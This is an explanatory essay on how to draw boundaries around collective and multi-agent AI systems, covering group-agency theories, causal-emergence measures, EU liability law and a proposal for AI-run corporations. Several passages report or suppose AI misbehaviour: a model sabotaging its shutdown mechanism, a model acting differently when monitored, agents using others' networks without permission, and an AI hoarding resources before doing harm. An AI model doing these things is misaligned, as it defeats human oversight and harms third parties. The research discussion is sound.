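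A system could qualify without any chemistry if its processes depend on one another to continue, so the theory does not exclude machines in principle. But Stapleton and Froese say that nobody has yet built a group of software agents that meets the conditions. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros concluded that current large language models do not meet them either. If they are right, a group of such models could at most be an agent made of parts that are not agents. Stapleton and Froese call this a multi-system agent, and reserve "collective agency" for an agent whose members are agents too.

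### Flocks and colonies

The birds in a flock are clearly agents. In a well-known simulation by Craig Reynolds, each bird follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of nearby birds, and stay close to them. No bird leads, but the flock moves as a unit.

Stapleton and Froese think such a flock probably meets the asymmetry condition, because it moves itself. They leave open whether it meets the individuality condition, since it has no physical boundary but is a real pattern rather than something an observer imposes. They doubt that it meets the third condition. A flock exists exactly when the birds follow the rules, so it has no intermediate states in which it is struggling and could act to save itself.

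I think it is too quick to say that a flock's survival is all or nothing, because a flock can thin out before it breaks up, and the rule to stay close can pull it back together. The birds may be staying close only for their own sakes, but that is a different objection, about whose needs the behaviour serves.

An ant colony is a better candidate. Chemical markers distinguish its members from other ants, and some members guard the entrances. The colony also produces new members, and its ants keep its food supply and temperature within a safe range. Stapleton and Froese consider colonies perhaps the clearest example of a collective agent, although a colony moves to a new nest only because each ant walks there.

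The human body presents the opposite difficulty, because it controls its cells so closely, sometimes making them destroy themselves, that they may no longer count as agents. A collective agent in this sense must therefore be integrated enough to have its own needs, but not so integrated that its members no longer have needs of their own.

Close interaction can also change what the members do without creating an agent. Froese and colleagues simulated robots that each had a single artificial neuron. While the robots interacted, their neurons showed oscillations and chaos. In a continuous system, oscillation requires at least two variables and chaos at least three, so an analyst can't explain one robot's activity from its own neuron alone. This is strong evidence that the robots formed a larger system, but it does not show that the larger system had any needs.

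### A house with a hub and a house without one

Suppose house A keeps its hub, but the residents of house B remove theirs, and house B's thermostat, heat pump and battery then exchange messages directly. Whether either house forms its own judgements depends on how its devices reach decisions.

| Arrangement | Best candidate for an agent with its own beliefs and goals |
|---|---|
| House A, if the hub combines the devices' judgements | All four devices |
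| House A, if the hub ignores the others' judgements and gives orders | The hub, with the others as its sensors and tools |
| House B, if the three devices vote and act on the result | All three devices |
| House B, if each device only reacts to the messages it receives | No group; at most the single devices |

A hub is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. In the second row, the hub may even be a reason to draw a smaller boundary, because it makes the beliefs and goals easy to find in one device. The devices in the last row may still keep the house warm, but they resemble List's strikers, who achieve something together without becoming a group agent.

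The hub does affect what happens after a fault. Boer and Sileno use a distinction from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari between a totality, whose parts get their function mainly from their place in the whole, and an assemblage, whose parts could also work elsewhere. The failure of a part compromises a totality but only disturbs an assemblage. House A is somewhere in between, because its battery would work in another house but losing the hub could stop all joint decisions. In house B, the heat pump and battery could still vote after the thermostat failed, though they might tie.

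Neither house meets the enactive conditions. An installer chose the devices, and the residents set the target temperature. If the rooms fell to 10 °C, the residents would suffer, but the system would continue to exist.

House A could come a little closer. Suppose the battery powers the hub during power cuts, and the hub always keeps enough charge in the battery for this. The hub and the battery would then each help keep the other working. The hub could also issue digital keys to new devices and reject any device without one, much as ants use chemical markers. But the house still could not repair a worn-out battery or make a new one, and an engineer would have set the rule that keeps some charge in reserve.

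### Where the two criteria stop

On List and Pettit's view, an analyst should include a component only if the group's procedure gives it a role. The two houses do not become one agent just because their hubs exchange messages. They would also need a way to form joint judgements, such as a shared procedure for keeping their combined demand below a limit. Each house could still be an agent with its own procedure within this larger group. If each house has one vote, the larger group's members are the two houses, not their devices.

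The enactive criterion places an agent's boundary wherever the system itself produces and maintains one. For ordinary connected devices, there is usually no agent at any level by this criterion. That may be correct as a theory of agency, but it is little help to a safety tester, because several AI systems could combine their capabilities to carry out a cyberattack without maintaining themselves or having any needs.

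Stapleton and Froese also treat agency as something that comes in degrees and can vary over time. A lizard that plays dead lets its surroundings control it for a while, but it is still an agent. An analyst therefore has to choose how long to observe a group, because a process that looks passive over a minute may look active over a year, as plants do in time-lapse films.

On both views, it is unclear whether a leaderless swarm of drones is a collective agent. Suppose a hundred drones follow Reynolds's three rules. They hold no explicit vote, but each drone's direction affects its neighbours', and the swarm ends up with a common heading. An analyst could call that heading the swarm's judgement and the rules its procedure. List's conditions do not specify how explicit a group's beliefs and goals have to be, so they do not settle whether the swarm is a group agent or only coordinated activity.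 On the enactive view, the swarm would more plausibly be an agent if it also replaced lost drones and retreated when too few were left to stay together. It would then be acting to preserve itself, though an enactivist could still object that the need to do so came from its designer.

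## Choosing between levels and using several at once

The same devices can pass several tests for a collective agent at more than one level. House A might have its own voting procedure and respond to its tariff as one agent would, and the pair of houses might do the same. An analyst then has to choose one description or find a way to use several. Analysts usually choose based on the question the description has to answer.

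### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of how questions and levels fit together. He argued that to understand an information-processing system, we have to describe it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why that is the right thing to do. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

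One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it adds prices, and the rules of addition suit the task because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which a customer presents the goods. At the algorithmic level it might add digits from the right and carry. At the implementational level it might use metal wheels or electronic circuits.

Suppose a bedroom in house A is cold at 7:00. Each level suggests a different kind of fault.

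| Level | Description of house A | A fault that would leave the bedroom cold |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | It warms the rooms to 20 °C by 7:00 as cheaply as possible | Someone entered 17 °C as the target |
| Algorithmic | The hub estimates how long heating will take and starts the heat pump that much earlier | The estimate ignores the outdoor temperature |
| Implementational | Sensors, circuits and a compressor | The compressor has lost refrigerant |

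Replacing the compressor will not help if the target is wrong. But all three descriptions concern the same four devices, so Marr's levels don't determine whether house B belongs to the system. They constrain the boundary only indirectly. For example, if the goal is to keep the two houses' combined demand below 6 kilowatts, a description of house A alone cannot explain why its heat pump sometimes waits.

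### Whose interests the boundary includes

An analysis also serves somebody's purpose, which the people it affects may not share. This is the main concern of critical systems thinking, a tradition that grew out of management research. The philosopher C. West Churchman argued that choosing a system's boundary is an ethical judgement as well as a technical one, because the choice affects whose interests count. Researchers call questioning such choices boundary critique.

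Werner Ulrich, who studied with Churchman, turned the idea into twelve questions in 1983. They fall into four groups, and the analyst answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. Suppose the supplier offers to control the heat pumps and batteries in both houses to reduce peaks in demand. The table shows one question from each group.

| Topic | Question | As things are | As a resident might want them |
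|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? | The supplier's, and those of whoever pays the bill | Everyone who lives in the houses |
| Control | Who can change how it works? | The supplier | The supplier, with a veto for each house |
| Knowledge | Whose expertise counts? | The engineers' | Also that of residents who know which rooms get cold |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people it affects but does not involve? | Nobody | Someone independent of the supplier |

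Gerald Midgley later examined what happens when two groups draw different boundaries around the same problem. Some people or concerns then fall inside the wider boundary but outside the narrower one, and the groups often disagree about how much those people or concerns matter. If the supplier's boundary contains only devices and the residents' boundary also contains their comfort, the supplier will see a complaint about a cold room as irrelevant, while the residents will see it as central.

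These questions help an analyst decide whom to consult, but not which components act together. It would be a mistake to count people as part of the agent just because its behaviour affects them. A frail resident who never touches the controls may have the most to lose from the agent without being part of it, so the analyst needs separate lists of components and affected people.

### Effective information

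Could a calculation choose the level instead? The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his co-authors proposed one in 2013, based on a measure called effective information. As Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records what follows. Effective information measures how much the starting state tells us about the next state, on average:

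*EI* = (1/*n*) Σ *D*(next state after *s* ‖ next state overall)

The sum runs over the *n* states *s*. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose house A is always in one of four states: heating, charging, idle or locked after a fault. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. Once locked, it stays locked. We can calculate its effective information in four steps:

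1. The experimenter starts the house in each state a quarter of the time.
2. Overall, each state then also comes next a quarter of the time.
3. After heating, charging or idle, three states have probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, a divergence of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. After the locked state, one state has probability 1 instead of 1/4, a divergence of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

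Now suppose the analyst merges heating, charging and idle into one state called "running". The house then has two states, running and locked, and each always leads to itself. If the experimenter starts the house in each state half the time, the effective information is 1 bit, so the coarser description scores higher.

| Grouping of the four states | Effective information in bits |
|---|---|
| All separate | 0.81 |
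| Heating with charging; idle; locked | 0.92 |
| Heating, charging and idle together; locked | 1.00 |
| Idle with locked; heating; charging | 0.07 |
| All four together | 0 |

Of the fifteen ways to group the four states, the one in the third row has the highest score. Hoel calls this kind of gain causal emergence. It occurs here because heating, charging and idle all have the same effect on what comes next, so distinguishing them only adds uncertainty about the next state.

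The size of the description limits the score, since *n* states can give at most log₂ *n* bits. Going from four states to two lowers the limit from 2 bits to 1, but the house goes from using 41% of the limit to all of it, so its score still rises. A single state has a limit of 0 bits, so merging everything into one state can't give the best score if any other grouping has a positive score. The analyst therefore doesn't need to set a threshold for when to stop merging.

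### The objection to uniform interventions

In a 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected that the two scores come from different experiments. In the detailed experiment, house A starts locked a quarter of the time. In the coarse one it starts locked half the time. If we keep the starting conditions the same, the coarse description starts running with probability 3/4 and locked with probability 1/4. Its score is then

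3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81

which is exactly the score of the detailed description. Aaronson points out that under matching conditions the detailed state always gives at least as much predictive power as the coarse one, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one.

An analyst can make the mismatch as large as they like without changing the house, by dividing its states more finely. If an engineer divides "running" into 99 states instead of three, and the house still moves among them at random, the detailed score falls to 0.08 bits while the coarse score stays at 1.

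Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, defend separate experiments at each level. Someone who wants to know what a light switch does compares "up" with "down" and doesn't weight the two positions by how many arrangements of atoms each one allows. This argument works if a tester can set the house to running or locked and wants to know what each setting does. It doesn't show that the coarse description predicts an ordinary week better, since the house might be locked for only one day a year. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) also reports the criticism that there is no empirical basis for preferring a uniform distribution to any other. Researchers still use one, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) applies it directly to the coarse states.

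Other measures of causation depend less on this choice. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested several measures with several distributions of interventions, and found gains at the coarser level in every condition except one. The exception was overall effective information with the distribution the system itself produces, which is close to the comparison Aaronson wanted. *Consilience in Causation*, apparently a later version of the paper, reports gains for more than a dozen measures. The gains are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one formula, though a measure can also rise for reasons that have little to do with prediction.

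The survey describes the second difficulty as ambiguity. "Running" is a good category for predicting whether the house will lock, but it covers both heating and charging, which affect the bedroom's temperature very differently. An instruction to "set the house to running" doesn't specify which effect to expect. In one of Hoel's examples, the best grouping merges seven states even though they lead to the next state with different probabilities. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a later correction, which also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to an accuracy that the analyst must choose.

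### Hoel's revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts two faults in the original theory. It needed the uniform distribution in order to find any gain, and it returned a single best level even for systems, such as computers, that seem to work at several. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), keeps the same solution. The new score is

score = determinism + specificity − 1

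Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states tend to have different successors. Both range from 0 to 1 whatever the number of states, *n*, so the limit no longer falls as the description gets coarser. With uniform interventions, the new score is effective information divided by log₂ *n*.

The analyst then follows a path from the most detailed description to a coarser one and credits each level with what it adds. The results for House A follow.

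| Level | Score | Gain over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.41 | |
| Heating with charging; idle; locked | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Running; locked | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The coarsest level contributes most, but the others also contribute, so the analyst can keep them. Jansma and Hoel extend the calculation from one path to every possible grouping, and credit each level only with its gain over the best of the finer levels it could be built from. In one of their examples, only five of the 52 possible groupings of a five-state system contribute. The largest contribution comes from the grouping that most people would choose by looking at a diagram of the system.

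Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each level but no longer requires it. Even with Aaronson's matching distributions, the score for house A rises from 0.41 to 0.81. This is a weaker reply than it seems, because both descriptions contain 0.81 bits. The score rises only because the formula divides that figure by 2 to get the first score and by 1 to get the second.

Another of Hoel's examples separates the two issues. Eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within whichever block it is in. Because the blocks are the same size, a uniform distribution over the states is also uniform over the blocks. The original measure gives 1 bit at both levels, while the revised score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks. Hoel regards the original result as a failure to detect a real gain, but the tie is the right answer for someone who wants to know how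 much each description predicts.

The revised score is best understood as measuring efficiency, or how fully a level's distinctions determine what happens next. A tester has good reason to prefer an efficient description when explaining or controlling a system. Aaronson's point about prediction still holds, so a high score isn't evidence that the detailed description is missing something.

### States and devices

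Jansma and Hoel note that the states of an eight-state system can be grouped in 4,140 ways. The eight devices in the two-house example can also be grouped in 4,140 ways, but those are groups of devices rather than states. Eight devices that can each be on or off have 256 joint states, so Jansma and Hoel's calculation would need a table of 65,536 probabilities. They assume that the analyst knows every entry in such a table, and the largest networks they analyse have 40 states.

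Effective information can help an analyst choose a level of description, but not the members of a collective agent. Even with perfect data, calculating it wouldn't determine whether hub B belongs with house A, because the analyst has to decide which devices to include before listing their joint states. Merging the states "heating" and "charging" then makes the description coarser but doesn't change the boundary.

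### When the whole acts back on the parts

So far we have treated levels as alternatives. In many systems, however, the behaviour of the whole results from the parts and then changes what the parts do. Casadei represents this loop with two equations, which we can write as

Φ = *f*(*E*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

new *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ = Ψ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *E*, Φ)

Here *E* is the environment, each *a* is the state of one agent, and Φ is the outcome for the whole group. The first equation describes how the parts affect the whole. The second describes how the whole affects the parts, which Casadei and others call downward causation. The electricity price is an everyday example. It depends on how much electricity all households use, and each household responds to it.

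Suppose the heat pump in each of the two houses draws 2 kilowatts and runs whenever the price is low. The supplier sets a high price for any hour after one in which combined demand was above 3 kilowatts. In the first hour the price is low, so both pumps run and demand is 4 kilowatts. In the second hour the price is high, so both stop and demand falls to zero. In the third hour the price is low again and both restart.

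A tester who examined house A at a fixed price would find nothing wrong with it. Someone who looked only at average combined demand would see 2 kilowatts, safely below the limit. The fault appears when the tester models both the rule in each house and the price that results from the houses' joint behaviour.

The tester can sometimes drop the lower level after finding the pattern. In this case, a combined demand of 4 kilowatts always leads to 0, and 0 always leads to 4, so the current combined demand is enough to predict the next. Casadei mentions a related property from research on complex systems, computational closure, which a process has when it is self-contained in how it handles information. The property is easily lost, for example if hub B reacts an hour late and so follows the previous hour's price.

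| Hour | House A | House B | Combined demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kW | 2 kW | 4 kW |
| 2 | 0 | 2 kW | 2 kW |
| 3 | 2 kW | 0 | 2 kW |
| 4 | 2 kW | 2 kW | 4 kW |
| 5 | 0 | 2 kW | 2 kW |

A combined demand of 2 kilowatts now leads to 2 kilowatts after the second hour and to 4 after the third. To predict from the current hour alone which will happen, the tester has to know which house is running.

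Real systems are rarely simple enough to analyze by hand. Casadei says testers generally simulate the group many times, with different sizes, disturbances and adversaries, and that the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. He suggests combining simulations with formal proofs and checks while the system is running.

### A systems theory of agentic AI

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying several levels of AI systems together. According to the paper, developers focus on what individual models can do and so underestimate the capabilities and risks that arise when models interact. Each agent has an internal loop of acting, sensing and adapting. Larger loops connect it with people, other agents and the rest of its environment, and each loop affects the others.

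To describe what a whole system can do, they define functional agency by three conditions:

- The system generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how its actions relate to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relation changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

Functional agency comes in degrees, but a thermostat has none because it has no model of outcomes and never adapts. A system can have functional agency without choosing its own goals.

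A group could meet these conditions even if none of its members did. Suppose hub A records how quickly the rooms warm up at each setting, a program in the battery chooses a new setting when the record changes, and the heat pump applies it. The house then acts, models outcomes and adapts, though no single device does all three. This supports Miehling and colleagues' main claim that people can miss a capability of the whole by looking at its components separately. But house A and house B together also meet the conditions, because house A does. The definition is therefore much more useful for showing that a boundary is too small than for showing that it is too large.

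The paper's opening evidence is also weaker than its argument. It cites a model that behaved differently when monitored, and an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a user and renamed another user to match. Both are surprising behaviours of single agents, so they don't show that interaction between agents produces new capabilities, which is what a systems theory would have to explain.

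Riedl's 2025 guessing game is more relevant because it compares groups whose agents had the same task and feedback but different prompts. A tester could see the effect of giving each agent a persona by comparing the records of single agents, but would need the group's joint record to measure synergy. Synergy and alignment predicted success only in combination, so a tester who measured just one would have misjudged which groups worked well. Because the game is a small, artificial task, it shows that group-level measurements can matter but not how often they do.

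### The same kind of object at every level

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that a theory for such cases is still missing. The post is a conversation with Claude, an AI model, about agents composed of other agents, such as a company made up of departments. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that meets three requirements:

1. It uses the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract is not an agent.
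2. It can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases in which the larger agent gains agency at the expense of its members.
3. Its objects represent intentions in some way, such as through beliefs and goals.

Existing theories meet some of these requirements. Holons are described in the same way at every level, but the description need not include beliefs. In Jørgensen and colleagues' causal abstraction, both the detailed and the simpler model can contain agents, but the theory is more about when one model can replace the other than about how a group treats its members. Kulveit is interested in active inference, a theory related to the free energy principle, because it tries to express everything as beliefs. He compares the state of the field to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had many informal insights but no common mathematics. He also hopes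 to express what it would mean for a larger agent to be kind to the smaller ones inside it.

A reviewer of the post offers a toy model that helps to answer whether such a theory would remove the need to choose a level. In this model, a decision counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. The same test applies to one agent or to any group, so individual agents and groups are the same type of object.

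We can adapt the reviewer's example to the hubs. Suppose each hub can choose a day schedule, a night schedule or a coin toss between them, and both choose the coin toss. Hub A's choice could make sense individually if A wanted to match hub B and believed that B would always do the opposite of any schedule A definitely chose. The same is true of hub B. But the pair's choice cannot be the single best option for any joint preference. Two coin tosses give each of the four combinations of schedules a probability of 1/4, so the value of tossing both coins is the average of the four values, and at least one combination must be at least as good as that average. The two hubs therefore have intent individually but not collectively.

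If both hubs choose the night schedule instead, each hub passes the test and so does the pair. The analyst then has three agents, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. We should expect this from Kulveit's project, since he wants to study situations in which it is useful to treat both levels as agents. Describing both levels with the same type of object would make them easier to compare and might reveal that a group has no intent of its own, but the analyst would still have to choose when several levels pass. Kulveit also says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a real larger agent from a collection of agents. For now, he asks whether Dennett's intentional stance is useful for the group.

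### Comparing boundaries in practice

An analyst who cannot derive the right boundary can still find out how much depends on it. The procedure has three steps:

1. State the question and who needs the answer.
2. Analyse the system with at least two boundaries. A good second boundary adds something that might change the answer, such as the next part of a feedback loop.
3. Report which conclusions change and which stay the same.

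Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the two heat pumps can respond to the price without overloading a shared cable with a 3-kilowatt limit. Both hubs react promptly, and the price starts low. When the supplier's pricing rule is outside the boundary, the engineer treats the price as fixed.

| Conclusion | House A | Both houses | Both houses and the pricing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does house A follow its rule correctly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
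| Highest demand on the cable | 2 kW | 4 kW | 4 kW |
| Does demand settle? | Yes, at 2 kW | Yes, at 4 kW | No, it alternates between 4 kW and 0 |
| Would a permanently high price prevent the overload? | No overload found | Yes | Yes, but the supplier's rule never keeps the price high |

The engineer can report the first conclusion without mentioning a boundary. The overload appears only when the analysis includes house B, and the alternation only when it includes the pricing rule. To report that "demand settles", the engineer would therefore have to add "if the price stays fixed".

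Boundary critique suggests comparing these boundaries with one that includes the residents, who are outside all of them. Their rooms may get cold every second hour, and if a resident responds by plugging in an electric heater, the demand on the cable changes again.

The comparison can also help the engineer decide when to stop adding houses. If a third house uses a different cable and has no effect on the price, including it changes none of the rows, so the engineer has a reason to leave it out of this analysis. That reason applies only to the third house, because a fourth might share the cable.

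## Drawing the boundary to assign legal responsibility

A court that awards damages has to settle on one boundary so that it can decide who pays, whereas an engineer can analyse the same system under several boundaries and compare the results. Suppose the thermostat in house A leaves the heating off during a frost and a pipe bursts. The thermostat may have correctly followed a wrong schedule sent by its manufacturer's server. If the resident claims that the thermostat was defective, the claim depends on whether the server counts as part of the thermostat.

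### Connected products in EU law

Two European Union laws contain similar tests for where to draw the boundary when assigning legal responsibility. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) imposes cybersecurity requirements on companies that make, import or distribute connected products. The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product includes its "remote data processing". According to the definition in Springlex's *CRA regulation* (2024), an online copy of the text, this means processing that meets three conditions:

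1. It happens at a distance from the product.
2. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or is responsible for whoever did.
3. The product could not perform one of its functions without it.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, gives cloud computing as a typical example of remote processing. Sorena gives the example of a phone app that needs a database the manufacturer provides.

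The Product Liability Directive does not cover services as such, but it treats some digital services, called related services, as components of a product. Under the recitals of the 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, a service qualifies if it is both necessary for one of the product's functions and within the manufacturer's control. One example in the recitals is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The recitals include such services because they affect safety as much as physical parts do. Liability is "no-fault", so an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

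Under the adopted directive, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect resulted from a related service within the manufacturer's control, a software update or the lack of an update.

Both laws therefore combine a test of function with a test of who is in charge. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the second test is who developed the software or was responsible for its development. Under the directive, it is who controls the service, and a manufacturer might control a service that another company wrote. The table applies the tests to hypothetical cases involving the thermostat in house A, and a court might disagree about the details.

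| Candidate | Does the thermostat lose a function without it? | Is the manufacturer in charge of it? | Part of the thermostat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's server that plans the heating | Yes | Yes | Yes, under both laws |
| The manufacturer's server that passes on commands from a phone | Yes, remote control | Yes | Yes, under both laws |
| Another company's weather forecasts, used to plan the heating | Yes | It did not develop them, but may control the service | Not under the act; under the directive, only if the manufacturer controls the service |
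| The manufacturer's payroll system | No | Yes | No |
| The electricity supply | Yes | No | No |

The resident with the burst pipe can therefore treat the wrong schedule as a defect in the thermostat. This is true even though the thermostat can fall back on a fixed timetable when the server is down, because losing *one* function is enough.

These tests avoid most of the stopping problem because they start from one product and compare every candidate with it. The manufacturer's server may serve 100,000 other thermostats, but thermostat A works without them, so they fall outside the product's boundary. The server is then part of 100,001 products. That would be awkward for a theory of agents, but it is not a problem in court because each claim concerns one product.

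The tests become less clear when products depend on each other. Suppose one manufacturer makes the thermostats in both houses, and thermostat A uses readings from thermostat B to predict how fast the street is cooling. Thermostat B processes data at a distance, the manufacturer developed its software, and thermostat A would lose a function without that processing. Read literally, the Cyber Resilience Act's definition would make thermostat B's processing part of thermostat A.

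The tests also don't identify house A as a unit. If four companies made its four devices, the law recognises four products. Several companies can be liable for the same damage, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists the provider of a related service among those the proposal covers. But the resident still has to show that something was defective, which may be hard if every device followed its specification and the damage came from their combination.

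The laws take effect in stages. According to DLA Piper, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. The product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must bring their national laws into line by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). In December 2026, a manufacturer must therefore report a severe security incident, but most of the act's other requirements do not yet apply. A thermostat already in use in November 2026 stays under the old liability rules.

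### Thin and thick identity

The EU tests require an identifiable product and manufacturer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which both are hard to identify.

In the story, set in 2030, a resident accepts an offer from Anthropic's Claude to speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7, a fictional future model. A group of small agents built on the open-source model Qwen examines the router and nearby networks, and the Alexa voice assistant coordinates with the others. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60% better.

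Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. The home has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service with its own AI agents. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections, and nobody admits to running it. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in the story. The eighteen Claudes could be one agent or eighteen, and the Qwen agents could be separate agents or extensions of the Claudes.

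They distinguish two problems. *Thin identity* connects an AI system's act to the human or company behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. If one user had set up the whole scheme, thin identity would lead investigators to that user, and it would also help them identify someone who had only been careless. But people who deploy AI agents have a reason to make them hard to trace, and starting another copy of an agent is much easier than stealing a person's identity.

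*Thick identity* means sorting AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can give each agent a reason to behave well. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because users cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They compare a legal system without thick identity to one in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murders but the employee could not.

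In their example, Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But suppose both are satisfied as long as *either* of them succeeds. Anna will then happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so the law has to penalise both, as if they were one agent.

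One rule for drawing the boundary is to group systems together if each system's goal is met equally well whichever of them succeeds. Being copies of the same model is not enough. One copy of Claude might have the goal that *somebody* helps the user, while another might have the goal of helping the user *itself*. Copies with the second kind of goal could compete with one another.

Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that AI models behave differently depending on what a shutdown affects. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when researchers asked it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" rather than "yourself". When the prompt described the machine as hosting the model's only copy, models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested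 concern to their copies. But replacing "yourself" with "the machine" affected only o3 among the models tested, and a model can be sensitive to wording without having stable goals about its copies.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

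1. An identified human owner registers the company, whose assets might include money and computing power.
2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the company may legally do.
3. The manager gives other AI systems *tokens*, digital permissions with limits on what they allow and for how long.
4. A bank or other business checks each key or token against a public registry before dealing with the company.
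5. Any act with a valid key or token legally counts as the company's own.

In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might receive a token that lets it read the settings but not change them, and another might receive a token that lets it spend up to $100. The GPT-7 service could only read the settings. Investigators could trace an approved purchase from its token to the company and then to the owner, without deciding whether two copies of Claude are the same agent. The company could not escape liability by arguing that a copy had exceeded its instructions.

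Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company, as with an ordinary corporation. Courts could still hold them personally liable, for instance if they had used the company to hide fraud or left it with too little money.

Keys and tokens provide thin identity, but an A-corp could issue them to AI systems with conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues expect incentives to prevent this. AI agents need computing power and other resources to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds those resources. If an AI manager gives broad powers to a system with different goals, that system may waste the A-corp's assets or incur a large fine. The manager has a reason to give broad powers only to systems that share its goals, and narrow permissions to the rest.

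In one example, one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen copy research airport taxis but not buy plane tickets. It could extend those permissions later if their goals turned out to be compatible. The Copenhagen copy might accept these limits because it can do nothing without resources.

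Arbel and colleagues' slogan is that A-corps "create markets for personal identity". They expect selection to eliminate companies in which a manager has misjudged another system's goals. Managers with conflicting goals will each hurry to spend the company's assets before the other does. The company will then run out of money and lose its computing power, while better-organised companies survive.

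They do not think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian cannot check an AI-driven car's credentials before it hits them, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They argue that the law should eventually require registration for AI agents that act in public, and require businesses to check their credentials. Lawmakers could start with high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

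### Three objections and their replies

Arbel and colleagues say their proposal requires only that AI systems behave in goal-directed ways, so it does not depend on their having desires and fears, as critics might object. An agent that changes its plan when a website is down might also change it when the plan would cost money. This seems right, and they support it with an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and watch language models respond. But even a convincing response would be evidence only about single decisions, not about whether a group of agents keeps the same goals for months.

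A second worry is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough resources to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it collect them. The reply is that the resources would be visible, so courts could seize them. AI agents would also have a lawful way to pursue their goals, and other A-corps that benefited from trade would have a reason to stop a dangerous one. But seizure only works if someone notices the danger in time, because taking the A-corp's money after a disaster cannot undo it.

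The third objection is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep them out of critical sectors. These are familiar policies, but they depend on governments staying strong enough to impose them, which they might not if A-corps controlled much of the economy.

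Arbel and colleagues also mention internal dysfunction, criminals who switch identities and catastrophic one-off harms as important objections, but do not answer them separately.

### Would selection produce coherent groups?

Selection removes companies that run out of money, and conflicting goals are only one reason they do. An A-corp whose managers work against one another could survive for years if it owned a valuable patent, and a perfectly coherent one could fail because nobody wanted its product. Ordinary companies, which Arbel and colleagues use as their model, often survive with departments that want different things. Competition probably eliminates the worst internal conflicts, but that falls far short of making each company's goals coherent.

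Human owners complicate the argument further. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who dislikes how the AI managers spend money can withdraw it as dividends and close the company. An owner can presumably also add money to a failing company. Selection would then favour companies that please their owners, whether or not the AI systems inside them share a goal.

A more serious problem for the boundary is that incentives and selection don't bring systems with the same goal into one company. At best, they keep systems with different goals out of the same company. Limited liability also gives systems that share a goal a reason to stay in separate companies.

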